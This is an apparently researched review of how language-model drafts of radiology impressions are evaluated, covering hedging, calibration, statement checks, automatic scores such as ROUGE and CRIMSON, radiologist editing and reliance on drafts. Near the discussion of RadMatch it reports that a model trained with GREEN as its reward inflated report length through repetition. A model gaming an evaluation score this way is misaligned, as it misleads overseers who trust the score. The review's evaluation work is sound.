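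Physicians' responses to a hedge also depend on more than the probability they attach to it. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?*, many radiologists and primary care providers took "cannot exclude metastatic disease" to mean a 0% chance of metastasis. Yet *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a study by Rosenkrantz that put the likelihood of follow-up imaging at 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and at 2% after "benign cyst". The studies and phrases differ, but together the results suggest that physicians may order a scan for a disease they consider very unlikely, perhaps because they don't want to ignore a written warning.

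Hedges can lead to treatment as well as tests. In *Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism* (2025), Westafer, Walsh and colleagues interviewed 42 emergency and hospital physicians about CT reports that left it unclear whether the patient had a lung clot. Many saw starting blood thinners as the cautious choice and left further testing to whoever treated the patient next. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so an unnecessary hedge about a clot can harm patients.

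### When a hedge is justified

A hedge is useful if it tells the reader something about the patient. One way to test this is to compare how often the disease $D$ is present with and without the phrase:

$$P(D \mid \text{phrase}) - P(D \mid \text{no phrase})$$

If the difference is close to zero, the phrase adds no information, however sensible it sounds.

Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, sorted 983 CT reports on patients with suspected appendicitis by the wording of the impression, then checked the final diagnoses. Two radiologists reread the 152 uncertain reports, without the images, to infer what the original radiologist had meant. They judged that 33 were meant to describe a normal appendix. For example, one radiologist had written that appendicitis "cannot be excluded" when the appendix was only borderline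 in size.

| Wording of the report | Reports | Patients with appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Uncertain, but negative on rereading | 33 | 1 (3.0%) |
| Still uncertain on rereading | 119 | 53 (44.5%) |
| Positive | 352 | 335 (95.2%) |

Most of the uncertainty was justified. Nearly half the patients in the third group had appendicitis, and a surgeon would want to know that the scan was inconclusive. The 33 hedges in the second group added little, because those patients were almost as unlikely to have appendicitis as those with plainly negative reports. However, with only 33 patients, the true rate of appendicitis in that group could be as high as about 16%. Some of these reports may also have been labelled "uncertain" because the researchers' rules put any unclear wording in that category.

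The same study suggests that a model may sometimes have good reason to hedge more than a radiologist. The researchers also classified the scans with fixed rules based on the diameter of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. The rules left 27.9% or 46.1% of cases uncertain, depending on the diameter treated as abnormal, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. A model that receives only the findings is somewhat like those rules, because it can't look at the appendix again. Similarly, McCoubrie (2026) argues in *The rules of actionable reporting* that radiologists hedge less when the ordering physician supplies a clear history and question.

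McCoubrie also describes a less defensible motive, the fear of being blamed for a missed disease. Radiologists with this fear may flag every abnormality and advise further investigation "just in case". This is an experienced radiologist's observation, not a measurement. If he is right, a model fine-tuned on such reports would probably learn the habit too.

### Why the usual questions let hedging through

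Suppose a model adds this sentence to an impression for the invented chest CT case: "Small left pleural effusion; malignancy cannot be excluded, recommend repeat CT." The findings mention only the effusion. A rater asked which impression contains less false information has little reason to object, because the findings don't rule out malignancy and cancer causes some effusions. A strict rater might call the sentence unsupported, but impressions are supposed to suggest possible diagnoses, so most raters would probably accept it.

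The sentence may help the model on completeness, since it covers a possibility that the radiologist's impression leaves out. Only the conciseness question clearly counts against the sentence, and only if the rater considers a possible cancer unimportant. This impression could therefore win on completeness, tie on correctness and lose on conciseness. If the three questions are pooled, as in the abstract of the 2023 Stanford study, it would be "better or equivalent" on two out of three. The Stanford raters were also told to disregard recommendations for further studies, so unnecessary advice should not have lowered GPT-4's ratings.

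The cost becomes visible only when someone follows the patients. In an invented set of 1,000 impressions, a model adds a possible disease and advises a scan in 300. The disease is present in 2% of those patients:

$$300 \times 0.02 = 6 \qquad\qquad 300 - 6 = 294$$

If all 300 patients have the scan, 6 scans find the disease and 294 do not. None of the 300 statements was false, because each described the disease only as possible.

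The advice may still be good. Fifty scans for each case found might be worthwhile for a curable cancer but wasteful for a harmless cyst. It also matters how many of the other 700 patients have the disease. If 14 do, the rate is 2% in both groups, and the model did no better than choosing 300 patients at random. If only one does, the model picked out six of the seven patients with the disease. The 300 impressions could read the same either way, so raters who see only the text can't tell which is true.

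Checking whether the wording matches the true probability helps with some of this. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a range of probabilities rather than a single number, because readers interpret it differently. They call a writer calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = S$$

where $S$ is the probability that the phrase conveys and $Y$ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. Of the patients whose radiologist conveys a 30% chance of pneumonia, for example, 30% should have it. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* describes the results for radiologists, who were generally overconfident about ambiguous conditions such as infection and underconfident about common ones such as atelectasis.

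A model that writes "may represent" when the disease is present in 2% of cases would do badly on this test, because radiologists take that phrase to mean roughly 50%. But if readers take "cannot be excluded" to mean about 2%, the 300 warnings in the example are calibrated. They could still be useless if the other 700 patients have the same 2% risk.

### The 2026 study of nuclear medicine impressions

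*Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* did ask raters about certainty and advice. Three nuclear medicine physicians in Ottawa rated 200 PET/CT impressions, 100 by trainees and 100 by ChatGPT-4o, without knowing the source of each. The model received the clinical history, technical section and findings, all written by trainees. The trainees could also consult clinical notes, pathology reports and earlier scans when writing their own impressions. The raters saw only the written report.

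The two sets of impressions came from different reports, so a difference in scores may partly reflect a difference in patients. The paper lists the cancer types for only 100 scans, so readers cannot check how similar the two sets were. Most impressions had just one rater. Agreement between raters was substantial (a kappa of 0.71), but it was calculated from at most 20 cases that more than one person rated.

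| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 92% | 91% |
| At least one certainty term | 94% | 81% |
| Level of certainty (0 to 5) | 4.23 | 3.69 |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | 4.49 | 4.35 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.09 |
| Organization (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.39 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.14 |
| Includes an action plan | 67% | 38% |
| Possible negative medicolegal impact | 3% | 4% |

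The differences in completeness and in both measures of certainty were statistically significant. But only ChatGPT-4o was instructed to use predefined certainty terms, give a diagnosis or differential, and suggest next steps, so its higher rates of certainty terms and action plans mainly reflect those instructions.

The researchers conclude that the model tended to express more confidence, but this depends on how they scored impressions without a certainty term. They scored certainty terms from 1 (very low probability) to 5 (highest) and gave impressions with no term a 0. Dividing each group's mean score by the share of its impressions that contained a term gives the average for those impressions alone, which is about 4.50 (4.23/0.94) for ChatGPT-4o and 4.56 (3.69/0.81) for the trainees. Both groups therefore expressed about the same certainty when they used such terms. The 0 is also misleading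 because a trainee who writes "complete response to treatment" with no qualifier is being as definite as possible.

The raters' comments suggest the opposite. Seven criticisms of ChatGPT-4o's impressions and four of the trainees' impressions came under the theme "uncertainty/lack of qualifiers", which the researchers take as a sign that the model was more tentative. But a comment under this theme could object to either too much caution or too little. The paper reports P = .046 for this difference, while Fisher's exact test on 7 and 4 out of 100 gives about 0.54. For complaints about length, three against none, the test gives about 0.25 instead of the published .04. The abstract's figures also don't match the detailed results. According to the abstract, raters criticized the accuracy of trainees' impressions more often than the model's (74% against 19%), but the paper's table lists three such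 comments for each.

The action plan counts come closest to measuring unnecessary advice. When a plan was expected, ChatGPT-4o included one in 67 of 81 impressions (82.7%) and the trainees in 38 of 64 (59.4%). The model wrote 67 plans in total and the trainees 38, so neither ever gave a plan where none was expected. A more likely explanation than perfect judgment is that seeing a sensible plan led raters to consider one appropriate. This would also explain why they expected plans in 81 of the model's cases but only 64 of the trainees', a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Differences between the patients could also explain the gap. To measure unnecessary advice properly, the raters would have had to decide, before reading the impression, whether each patient needed a plan.

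### How much models hedge and what they advise

The claim that language models hedge too much in impressions still rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. Chen and colleagues counted hedge words in text from a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. The model used "appears" 8.11 times per 1,000 words, compared with 2.03 in radiologists' reports, and "suggestive of" 4.74 times, compared with 0.49. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the model on sentences rewritten to include such phrases, and they may have counted its written reasoning as well as its finished reports. The result shows that training can easily increase hedging, but it is weak evidence of how often a model hedges when it summarizes findings.

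Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, had GPT-4o draft impressions for chest CT scans at the Mayo Clinic. For one scan, the radiologist's impression was "Negative CT angiogram of the chest." Without example reports in its prompt, GPT-4o added that the heart was slightly enlarged and wrote "clinical correlation recommended", a stock phrase that leaves the physician to work out what the finding means. When the prompt included similar reports with their impressions, GPT-4o still mentioned the heart but left out the advice.

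A radiologist reviewed the 50 GPT-4o impressions that least resembled the originals and found that 37 had the wrong priorities or redundant details. Another 8 had invented or missing content. If each impression was put in only one category, that leaves at most 5 for the category that included unsupported recommendations. Some unnecessary advice may have been counted as redundant detail, though. Because the researchers chose the least similar impressions, these counts don't show how common the faults are overall.

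There is better evidence on whether models give suitable advice when asked. In *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* (2026), GPT-4o recommended the type and timing of follow-up examinations for routine reports. Two board-certified radiologists judged its advice against published recommendations and found it about as good as an experienced radiologist's and better than a resident's. The paper also cites a study of 1,009 chest CT reports in which advice on lung nodules from GPT-4o-mini and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo agreed with guidelines in 92.8% and 94.6% of cases. At most 3.5% of the recommendations were harmful. The older model in the Wisconsin PET study did worse than physicians on recommendations.

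A model that gives good advice when asked may still recommend follow-up that a patient doesn't need. To count unnecessary recommendations, researchers would have to include many patients who need no follow-up and let the model either suggest it or leave it out. It is also an inference that a model's hedged wording leads to unnecessary scans. Studies have linked uncertain wording to more imaging, including one in which uncertain ultrasound reports on children more often led to CT, but radiologists wrote those reports. It seems reasonable to expect physicians to react the same way to "cannot be excluded" when a model writes it, especially once a radiologist has signed the report.

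### When a summary loses the hedge

Shortening findings can also remove warnings of uncertainty that the reader needs. Suppose the findings describe a "possible small embolus in the right lower lobe, limited by motion" and the impression reads "Small embolus in the right lower lobe." The size and location are right and the impression is shorter, so it may score well on conciseness. But a physician who reads only the impression may start blood thinners for what could be an image artifact caused by the patient's breathing.

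A negative result can lose its qualification in the same way. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026) gives the example "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level." The last four words mean that the scan could not rule out clots in the smaller arteries. Without those words, the sentence reads as ruling out pulmonary embolism altogether.

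Unlike an added hedge, a dropped hedge contradicts the source text, so a careful rater can mark it as incorrect. But the difference may be only a word or two, and physicians disagree on how much some of those words matter. The Ottawa researchers take "likely" to mean about 75%, while Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues put "likely" appendicitis in the same category as appendicitis with no qualifier, so dropping "likely" would not change the category. The factual score that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 would not detect the change either, because it ignored such qualifiers.

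One of the Mayo Clinic examples shows how easily certainty can shift. GPT-4o wrote two impressions from the same scan findings, one with similar reports in its prompt and one without. In one, a small liver lesion is "likely a hepatic cyst or hemangioma" (a benign growth of blood vessels), and in the other it is "consistent with" one. On the Ottawa scale, "likely" means a probability of about 75% and "consistent with" means over 90%. GPT-4o must have changed the radiologist's wording in at least one impression.

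The closest available measurement of this fault comes from summaries for patients. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (2025), four neuroradiologists each compared 30 summaries with the original reports. Of their 120 ratings, 14 (12%) said the summary overemphasized findings and 22 (18%) said it underemphasized them. They found no fabrications, so a check for invented content alone would have missed these problems. However, emphasis is broader than certainty, and summaries for patients have to simplify more than impressions do.

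## What statement checks and editing records add

A rater who compares two impressions for overall quality can easily miss that one has dropped the word "possible". Checking each statement against the findings makes this less likely, and physicians or software can do that check as part of a preference study. Researchers can also score drafts automatically, record what radiologists change before signing, and follow drafts in daily use.

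### Checking each statement

The checker splits the impression into statements that can each be true or false on their own, then looks for each one in the findings. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) uses three labels for this. A claim is "supported" if the report states the same finding with compatible presence, location and severity. It is "contradicted" if the report states the opposite or gives an incompatible side or severity, and "not addressed" if the report doesn't mention the finding. Impression B from the invented chest CT case gets these labels:

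| Statement in Impression B | Label |
|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Supported |
| 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe | Supported |
| The nodule is new since the prior CT | Not addressed |
| Small left pleural effusion | Supported |
| Indeterminate 1.2 cm left adrenal nodule | Supported |

The checker then looks in the impression for each important finding and finds all four. As before, precision is 0.8 and recall is 1.

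Unlike a vote, a statement check records which statement failed, so a physician can open the earlier scan and see whether the nodule is new. For Impression A, the record would list the adrenal nodule and the absence of pulmonary embolism as omissions.

Precision depends on how finely the checker splits the text. If the whole sentence about the lung nodule counts as one unsupported statement, three of the four statements are supported and precision is 0.75. If every size, side and description counts separately, nine of the ten statements are supported and precision is 0.9. A lenient checker could reach 1, because the definition of "supported" covers presence, location and severity but not change over time. Precision figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split the text the same way.

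The three labels don't cover certainty either. If the findings describe a "possible small embolus" and the impression drops "possible", the claim still counts as supported. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* separately checks whether the claim and the report each express uncertainty, so a mismatch would reveal the lost hedge. An added warning such as "malignancy cannot be excluded" would be classified as a hedged claim that the findings don't address. A physician can then decide whether it is a sensible interpretation.

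Someone has to decide whether a statement that goes beyond the findings is an error, because good impressions also contain such statements. A checker that treats every unsupported statement as an error will favour whichever source copies the findings most closely.

Corbière and colleagues check more details in RadMatch. After a language model has matched the findings in two reports, fixed rules and the model compare each pair on ten attributes, including certainty and change since an earlier scan. Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of these decisions across 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors that the software had counted. Of the 100 errors it had called significant, they agreed that only 75 were. Such software can probably find most discrepancies, but a physician should still decide which ones matter.

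### Software that compares impressions with findings

Statement checks also produce error rates, which preference votes can't. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had the open model Llama-3.3-70B draft impressions from the findings of 500 chest X-ray reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 then labelled 6.6% of the sentences in the drafts as unsupported, and 9.3% of the sentences in the findings as important but missing from the draft. That is about 0.3 unsupported sentences and 0.7 omissions per report.

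These rates are for the exact task at issue, so they are more useful than rates pooled from several kinds of medical text. But GPT-5's labels of what was important were based partly on the radiologist's own impression, so a draft could be marked as having an omission simply because it differed from that impression. Two clinicians checked the labels on only 15 of the X-ray reports. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

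The purpose of CARE is to flag suspect sentences for a clinician. A cheaper model judges each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software flags the sentence if the average is at or below a threshold $\lambda$. To set the threshold, the researchers take $n$ reports with known errors and choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

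Here $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of those reports in which at least one unsupported sentence would go unflagged, and $\alpha$ is the risk the hospital accepts. With $\alpha$ at 15%, 5.7% of the held-out X-ray test reports had an unsupported sentence that went unflagged. To achieve this, clinicians would have to review 24.4% of all sentences, and only about one flag in four or five would point to a real error. The guarantee holds only for reports like those used to set the threshold, and only if GPT-5's labels are right.

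Bedi and colleagues tested the flags with three clinicians, though on summaries of consultations and hospital stays, not radiology reports. Without flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, they highlighted 60.3% themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. The paper's main figure, 79.0%, counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software marked it. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without flags. Clinicians did not score the edited summaries, so it is unclear how many flagged omissions they would have found corrected.

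A simpler check tests only whether the impression as a whole agrees with the findings. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) built one using 30,633 reports from Oxford's hospitals. They left the findings unchanged and altered the conclusions, for example by swapping left and right, changing the severity or substituting another report's conclusion. A small model trained for this task found 94.7% of the altered conclusions and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the originals. Llama-3.3-70B, given instructions but not trained for the task, found 84.6% and wrongly flagged 14.2%.

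Even the lower of these false-alarm rates would be a nuisance in practice. If 20 of every 1,000 conclusions contradicted their findings, the small model would catch about 19 but also flag 57 sound conclusions, so three in four flags would be false. It could do worse on real errors, because the same program generated the errors in its training and test data. The planted errors did not include omitted findings or invented comparisons, so the test doesn't show whether the model would catch the faults in Impressions A and B.

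### What automatic scores measure

Most automatic scores compare a draft with a reference text, usually the radiologist's impression. The simplest form of ROUGE, the word-overlap score, is

$$\text{ROUGE} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the draft} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

Suppose the radiologist's impression in the invented case is the same as Impression B without "new since the prior CT". It then has 22 words, counting each number as one. Four drafts would score as follows:

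| Draft | Words | Shared | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the "No" before "pulmonary embolism" | 21 | 21 | 0.98 |
| Puts the effusion on the right | 22 | 21 | 0.95 |
| Impression B | 27 | 22 | 0.90 |
| Impression A | 13 | 13 | 0.74 |

The draft that reports a blood clot the patient doesn't have gets the highest score. ROUGE-L, a common version that uses the longest sequence of words appearing in the same order in both texts, gives the same four results.

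RadGraph compares the medical content of two texts rather than their wording. A program extracts observations, body parts and the relations between them (such as an effusion and its location) from both texts, then measures how much the two sets overlap. Correct paraphrases should therefore lose fewer points than they would if the score compared words. But the score gives every mismatch the same weight, so a missed tumour counts no more than a missing adjective.

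The newest scores ask a language model to find errors. One called GREEN has the model count clinically significant and insignificant errors in six categories. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, also weight each abnormal finding: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it requires action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it requires no action and 0 if it is expected or benign. When the result is not negative, the score is

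$$\frac{C - E_{\text{false}}}{W_{\text{ref}}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad C = \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + e_i}$$

$W_{\text{ref}}$ is the total weight of the findings in the reference, and $E_{\text{false}}$ is the total weight of invented findings. $C$ is the credit for findings that the draft includes. Each finding has a weight $w_i$ and a penalty $e_i$ for wrong details, which is 0.5 for each significant one.

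CRIMSON is designed for chest X-rays, but the invented CT case shows how the calculation works. If the lung nodule and the adrenal nodule each have a weight of 0.5 and the small effusion has 0.25, the total is 1.25. Impression A gets credit for the lung nodule and the effusion, so it scores 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. Impression B includes all three findings, but the unsupported "new" halves its credit for the lung nodule to 0.25, so it scores 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the language model classified "new" as a negligible detail, B would score 1.

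CRIMSON does not penalize Impression A for omitting "No pulmonary embolism", because it ignores normal findings. Its developers excluded them to avoid penalizing differences in style, since radiologists vary in how many they list. That makes sense for a long list of healthy organs, but not for this omission, which RadMatch would count as critical.

### How well the scores track physicians

Researchers usually test an automatic score by how well it correlates with physicians' ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The Wisconsin study, *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, compared 30 automatic scores with a physician's ratings of impressions by four models on 200 reports. The best score, which the researchers had adapted to the hospital's own PET reports, had a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for ROUGE-L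 and 0.38 for RadGraph. Two physicians' ratings correlated at 0.65, but that figure is imprecise because the second physician rated only 20 of the reports.

Van Veen and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2, but they tested whether raters comparing GPT-4's text with the human one had a stronger preference for either text when the two were less similar. A similarity score can't show which text is better, because it falls whether GPT-4 adds an important finding that the radiologist forgot or invents one.

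In Munich, Ziegelmayer and colleagues compared five automatic scores with radiologists' ratings for 25 chest X-rays. For the impressions that GPT-4 wrote from the findings, the correlations ranged from -0.18 to 0.18. The 0.18 was for RadCliQ, which estimates errors, so it was also in the wrong direction, with slightly better ratings for impressions that had more estimated errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant in the paper's table, though the one for RadGraph is described as significant in the text. With so few cases, the results are compatible with no relationship.

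The same scores did better on the impressions GPT-4 wrote from the X-ray alone, many of which were poor. RadGraph's correlation there was 0.47. The Wisconsin researchers had also deliberately included weak and strong models. Automatic scores may therefore be reasonably good at separating bad drafts from good ones but poor at ranking fairly good drafts against each other, which a comparison with radiologists usually requires.

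Newer scores do better, at least in their developers' own tests. On a collection of chest X-ray reports called ReXVal, CRIMSON's correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors was between 0.61 and 0.71, depending on how the drafts had been chosen. GREEN's was between 0.62 and 0.70. These are Kendall correlations, like those from Munich, and tend to be lower than the Spearman correlations from Wisconsin and Stanford. CRIMSON also ranked reports correctly in all 30 cases of a test that Baharoon and colleagues designed themselves, compared with 10 for GREEN and 2 for ROUGE-L. The test cases illustrate the principles behind CRIMSON, so its high score is unsurprising.

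Other researchers found much lower correlations. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* reports 0.20 to 0.30 for CRIMSON and 0.29 to 0.43 for GREEN on two other collections. These collections may be harder, and the researchers did not use the language model that CRIMSON was built on. Their own score, VERT, had higher correlations than both, at 0.33 to 0.45, so they too found that their own score did best. They also found that such scores tend to miscount errors such as omissions.

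RadMatch has the strongest published results. Its correlation on ReXVal was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between experts. On body CT reports, it reached 0.45 for significant errors, slightly above the 0.40 between two radiologists. That comparison reflects the radiologists' frequent disagreement about which errors were significant as much as it reflects the software's performance. The radiologists agreed much better on the total number of errors (0.69), and RadMatch's correlation was lower, at 0.53.

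The elaborate method may not be the reason for these results. When Corbière and colleagues simply asked the same language model for the number of significant errors, its answers tracked the radiologists about as well. With RadMatch, though, a physician can inspect each error behind the total, which matters because a model can exploit a score that nobody inspects. Corbière and colleagues cite a project that used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

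All these scores treat the reference as correct, so a model judged against the radiologist's impression can at best tie with the radiologist. Scoring both impressions against the findings would be fairer, but there is little evidence that automatic scores do this well. In the Wisconsin study, the seven scores that compared a draft with its source text had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.29. These were older, general-purpose measures, and a current language model would probably do better.

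### What radiologists change

Edits show whether and how a radiologist would change a draft, which a score can't show. Serapio and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, gave five chest radiologists the same 60 chest CT reports. Forty had an impression written by their fine-tuned model, and 20 had the radiologist's original signed impression. The readers did not see the images. They scored each impression out of 4 and could edit it.

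| Measure | Model's drafts | Radiologists' impressions | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy (out of 4) | 3.56 | 3.75 | 0.009 |
| Grammar (out of 4) | 3.92 | 3.87 | 0.15 |
| Style (out of 4) | 3.37 | 3.54 | 0.08 |
| Words changed | 12.3 | 5.7 | 0.003 |
| Editing time (seconds) | 18.3 | 12.2 | 0.13 |

The study's most valuable figures are those for impressions written by radiologists. Readers changed almost six words even in these, which another radiologist had considered finished. The 12.3 words changed in the model's drafts would, without that comparison, make the drafts look worse than they were. The difference of 6.6 words is a better estimate of the model's shortfall, but still a rough one, because the two sets of impressions came from different reports.

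The amount of editing was a poor guide to accuracy. The model's drafts scored highest for accuracy (3.66) on reports whose original impression was short, but readers changed those drafts the most, by 15.1 words. On reports with long original impressions, accuracy was slightly lower (3.58), but readers changed the drafts by only 7.7 words. This is probably because the model wrote too much. Serapio and colleagues note that it included details radiologists usually leave out of an impression, such as lymph node sizes and the image on which a finding appeared. Many of the changes may have removed accurate but unnecessary text.

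A serious error can take a single word to correct. In the draft with the lowest accuracy score, the model wrote "UIP" instead of "NSIP", a different pattern of lung scarring. The readers warned that this could harm the patient's care. In the invented case, correcting the side of an effusion changes one word, removing "new since the prior CT" deletes five, and including the two findings missing from Impression A adds nine. A count of changed words would rank these errors by the length of the correction. Researchers would learn more by sorting the edits by whether they address false statements, omissions, advice or style.

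Few edits can mean that the draft was good or that the radiologist hardly checked it. To tell which, researchers need a second person to review the signed report without knowing how it was written. Editing does remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

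Serapio and colleagues did not time radiologists writing an impression from scratch, so the 18.3-second editing time can't show whether the model saves time. Using a draft may even take longer. Yesil (2026), in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads*, describes a brain MRI study in which AI assistance shortened the initial reading from 61 to 53 seconds, but having AI draft the impression increased both editing time and the number of changes. Yesil blames awkward phrasing, though the figures in the article don't show the cause. The study is one of 101 reviewed in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, and Yesil reports that the reviewers judged none of them to be at low risk of bias.

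### Drafts in routine use

Radiologists already use such drafts. Microsoft's *Smart Impression*, a feature of the dictation program PowerScribe One, drafts the impression in the radiologist's own style. By default, it writes a draft when the radiologist asks for one. In automatic mode, it writes the draft once and does not update it when the findings change, unless the radiologist generates it again. If a radiologist dictates a left effusion, gets the draft and then corrects the findings to "right", the impression will still list a left effusion. Checking the signed report's impression against its findings would catch this error, but a preference study would not, because the draft matched the findings when the software wrote it.

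Microsoft tells users to review each draft for accuracy and lets them send feedback by choosing "looks good", "needs improvement" or "offensive, inappropriate, or biased", with an optional comment. These categories alone would not distinguish an invented finding from a clumsy sentence.

Published results for these products are mostly about speed. DOTmed's *Nuance accelerates the adoption of generative AI for radiology* repeats a claim by Nuance, the Microsoft company that makes PowerScribe, that users save up to a minute per examination, which is the best case rather than the average. Rad AI reports that productivity, measured in the units used to bill for medical work, rose 11% in a pilot with ten radiologists at the company LucidHealth. Neither figure measures whether the signed impressions contained more or fewer errors than before.

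RSNA Daily Bulletin (2022) describes an earlier study that looked at content, in which Parisa Kaviani and others at Mass General Brigham found "near-perfect agreement" between automatic impressions and those that radiologists had dictated for chest imaging. This agreement suggests that the automatic impressions contained few invented findings, but it can't show that they were better than the dictated ones or caught anything the radiologists had missed.

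Some studies of drafts in clinical use measure the quality of the finished report, but their tools write whole reports from images. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, radiologists worked faster with drafts, and report quality did not decline. The researchers compared the same radiologists with and without drafts, but without randomization, so other differences between the two sets of examinations could have contributed to the results. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* made a more direct comparison by having two junior radiologists report on each patient, one with a draft and one without. A senior radiologist finalized the reports. Quality averaged 4.36 with the draft and 4.12 without.

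Blinded review of signed reports is also possible on a much larger scale. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study that the company Aidoc released in November. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started from an AI draft. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports with the software and 4.4% without it. The study did not test impressions drafted from findings, because Aidoc's tool interprets the images. But the same kind of review would work for impressions, and at this scale could detect fairly rare errors.

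### Whether radiologists rely on wrong drafts

A wrong suggestion can strongly influence radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

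| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In one respect, radiologists probably rely less on a drafted impression than on the suggestions in the mammogram experiment. They have just examined the images and dictated the findings, so they should notice if the draft contradicts them. In the experiment, the suggestion could influence how they read the image itself. Almost a third of the experiment's later suggestions were also wrong, which is an unusually high error rate.

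In other respects, radiologists may be more likely to accept a drafted impression. A good draft reads like the radiologist's own writing, and the review suggests that fluent, confident language could increase reliance, although none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Radiologists may also become less careful after hundreds of accurate drafts. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites an estimate that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors when they double-check reports. That estimate applies when checking is their whole task, and they may miss more at the end of a long report.

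A direct test of how much radiologists rely on drafts would use past examinations. Researchers would remove an important finding from some drafts and add an invented comparison to others, then ask radiologists to dictate the findings and finish the reports at their normal speed, with the images and earlier scans available. The measure of reliance would be the share of planted errors left in the finished impressions. A control group writing without drafts would show how often radiologists make the same omissions on their own.
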